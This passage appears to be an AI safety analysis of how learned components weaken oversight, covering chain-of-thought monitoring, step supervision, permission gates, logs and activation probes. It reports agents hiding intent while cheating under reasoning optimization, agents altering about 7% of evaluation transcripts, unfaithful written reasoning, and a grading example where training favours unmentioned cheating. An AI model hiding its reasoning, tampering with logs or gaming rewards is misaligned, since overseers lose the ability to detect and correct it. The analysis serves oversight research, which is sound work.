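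Joint training can make the messages between agents misleading or unreadable. Suppose one agent extracts clauses from a contract, another marks each clause "safe" or "risky", and a third writes advice. A lawyer can test the second agent with clauses whose risk is known. If all three are then trained together to please clients, "risky" may come to mean "the client will want to hear about this", and the lawyer's test would no longer measure how the system uses the label. If the agents exchange vectors instead of words, the lawyer can't read the messages at all.

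Speech recognition counts against Drexler's picture, because one jointly trained network replaced the separate modules. Waymo's driving system is better evidence for his picture, since its jointly trained model still outputs lists that other software can check.

Researchers have built systems in which language models pass each other internal states instead of text. These states are useful only to a model trained to interpret them, so agents from different companies have a practical reason to keep using words. Copies of one model can interpret each other's states, so messages people can't read would probably appear first between them. Drexler proposed in 2021 that machines could share knowledge in structures built from learned vectors, and he hoped people would still be able to inspect them.

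### Supervision of reasoning steps

A reward for the final result doesn't measure how the model got there. In step supervision, also called process supervision, people or a reward model score every step. OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions and reported in 2023 that a reward model trained on them picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on final answers.

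Process supervision needs steps that a person can recognize and judge. DeepSeek tried it for its R1 model and reported in 2025 that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check. It rewarded final results instead, and that approach spread. Losing supervision of the steps matters most for work such as long research projects, where a wrong final result may look right.

Step supervision also conflicts with monitoring. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes its tests 60% of the time and a cheat always passes. A grader gives one point for passing and subtracts half a point if the reasoning mentions cheating. Honest attempts then average 0.6 points, while cheating earns 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't, so training favours cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention.

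*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found in experiments that when the reasoning text was optimized too much, agents hid their intent and still cheated at a significant rate. The paper suggests that keeping the text informative may require developers to give up the benefits of training it directly, a sacrifice it calls a "monitorability tax". Korbak and colleagues think some step supervision might improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, but they call this far from clear.

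### Permission gates and logs

Permission gates work only if actions pass through code outside the model, such as the control loop. Training can't move that code into the model, so gates are the least likely of these methods to fail. Typed tools and legal duties also give companies reasons to keep gates.

Gates on an agent's actions can still become less informative if agents use a command line instead of typed tools, or if a learned reviewer takes over the decision, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Gates also have no effect on information the model learned in training, because the model can recall it without taking an action.

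Logs have to be readable and stored where the agent can't change them. Because Codex's compacted history is encrypted, a user who keeps the full log still can't tell what the model carried forward. Henry reports that after the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation organization METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but an outside system that the agents couldn't write to would have kept a more accurate record.

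### Why replacing the tokenizer is different

When a learned component replaces a hand-designed one, the loss of oversight depends on whether anyone reads what passes through that component. A byte-level model still receives and produces ordinary text, even if it groups the bytes in ways no person chose, so the same monitor could read its reasoning. Replacing an optimizer or a data filter also leaves the text in place, though it may change what the model does. Replacing the words between two reasoning steps or two agents removes the text that a monitor reads.

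The number of learned components in a system is a poor guide to its safety. A system with a learned tokenizer, optimizer and data filter could still be easy to monitor, while one designed almost entirely by hand could be hard to monitor because it passes its intermediate reasoning along as vectors instead of text.

| Method | Structure it needs | Pressure to remove it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
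| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reasoning that the model has to write in readable language | Better base models need less text, and vectors carry more information | Monitor actions and internal activations |
| Task decomposition and AI services | Separate modules with readable messages | Joint training improves results, and vectors avoid the cost of writing and reading text | Require explicit outputs, and test modules separately |
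| Step supervision | Steps that a person can judge | Final results are cheaper to score | Check results more thoroughly, with fixed tests where possible |
| Permission gates | Actions that pass through outside code | Broad tools and learned approval reduce interruptions | Sandboxes and fixed limits |
| Logs | Readable records that the agent can't change | Compressed memory saves tokens | Records kept by the systems the agent acts on |

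### Could learned monitors take over?

One reply to these worries is that monitors can improve along with the models they watch. Anthropic's safety filter already uses a probe that reads activations instead of text, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become less dependable, so he suggests combining it with activation monitoring.

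This reply holds only if such tools can detect misbehaviour that nobody labelled in advance, during long tasks. Anthropic's probe performs an easier task, since it is trained on labelled examples of banned content. Henry quotes a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how networks compute their outputs, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". The investigation of the Hugging Face incident relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR's 91-page report on it never mentions interpretability. The investigators also couldn't query the main model, so better tools alone wouldn't have helped them.

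*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers another option, which is to train a model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. Researchers would have to show that the translations are accurate and not just fluent. While models still reason in words, researchers can test a translator by hiding the words from it and comparing its output with them. This test becomes much harder once models stop reasoning in words, which is a reason to build translators early.

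The same roadmap says developers who rely on this monitoring must show a model couldn't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. If the 30.9-minute result is roughly right, that is much harder to show for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Can developers pay to keep the text?

Developers can also choose to preserve readable reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text look good. Pachocki says the company has tried to avoid supervising reasoning since then. He says this is getting harder because models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

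Training may be able to restore some of what is lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

$$I(C;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

where X is the prompt, C the reasoning, Y the output and H the uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model takes one of two actions with equal probability, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning lets an observer predict the action with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53.

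Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, and monitoring improved for all three. The objective uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly reward a model for fooling one. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* treats legibility as a separate problem, and text written in a private code could still predict the output perfectly. The researchers also don't know how well the gains survive further training.

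Developers who promise to keep reasoning in text need evidence that the text remains useful and that competitors will accept the same disadvantage. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things: whether outsiders can examine the raw reasoning and the architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how well it reflects the model's computation, how much harm monitors miss, and how much reading the reasoning helps beyond watching actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report only some of these, and their methods differ too much for close comparison.

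Reporting alone may not be enough. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway, because its tests suggested that Astra respected security and safety limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that part of this evidence came from reading Astra's reasoning. OpenAI has said it won't accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment holds up in new situations. Outsiders can't hold OpenAI to this commitment until it discloses the limit.

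### How much safety did the structure provide?

Sceptics can reply that some of this structure only looked safe. A model can write a harmless explanation for an answer it reached in another way, as Astra did on the health questions. Modules that are harmless on their own can also combine into a harmful system. Losing a method that never caught anything does little harm.

To support this reply, someone would have to show that removing the structure leaves detection unchanged. For written reasoning, the evidence mostly suggests that detection would get worse. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues also note that the written reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful as one of several layers of safety.

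The advantage of monitoring reasoning as well as actions is shrinking, however. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that received only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, while monitors that received both actions and reasoning generally did worse. As an invented example, suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful runs from actions alone and 85 when it also has the reasoning. If those figures become 65 and 75, the gain from reasoning falls from 25 runs to 10, and a monitor with both actions and reasoning misses 25 runs instead of 15, even though monitoring from actions alone has improved.

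A similar comparison could test task decomposition. Researchers could build one system whose agents exchange text and another whose agents exchange vectors, plant the same faults in both, and count how many faults reviewers find in each.
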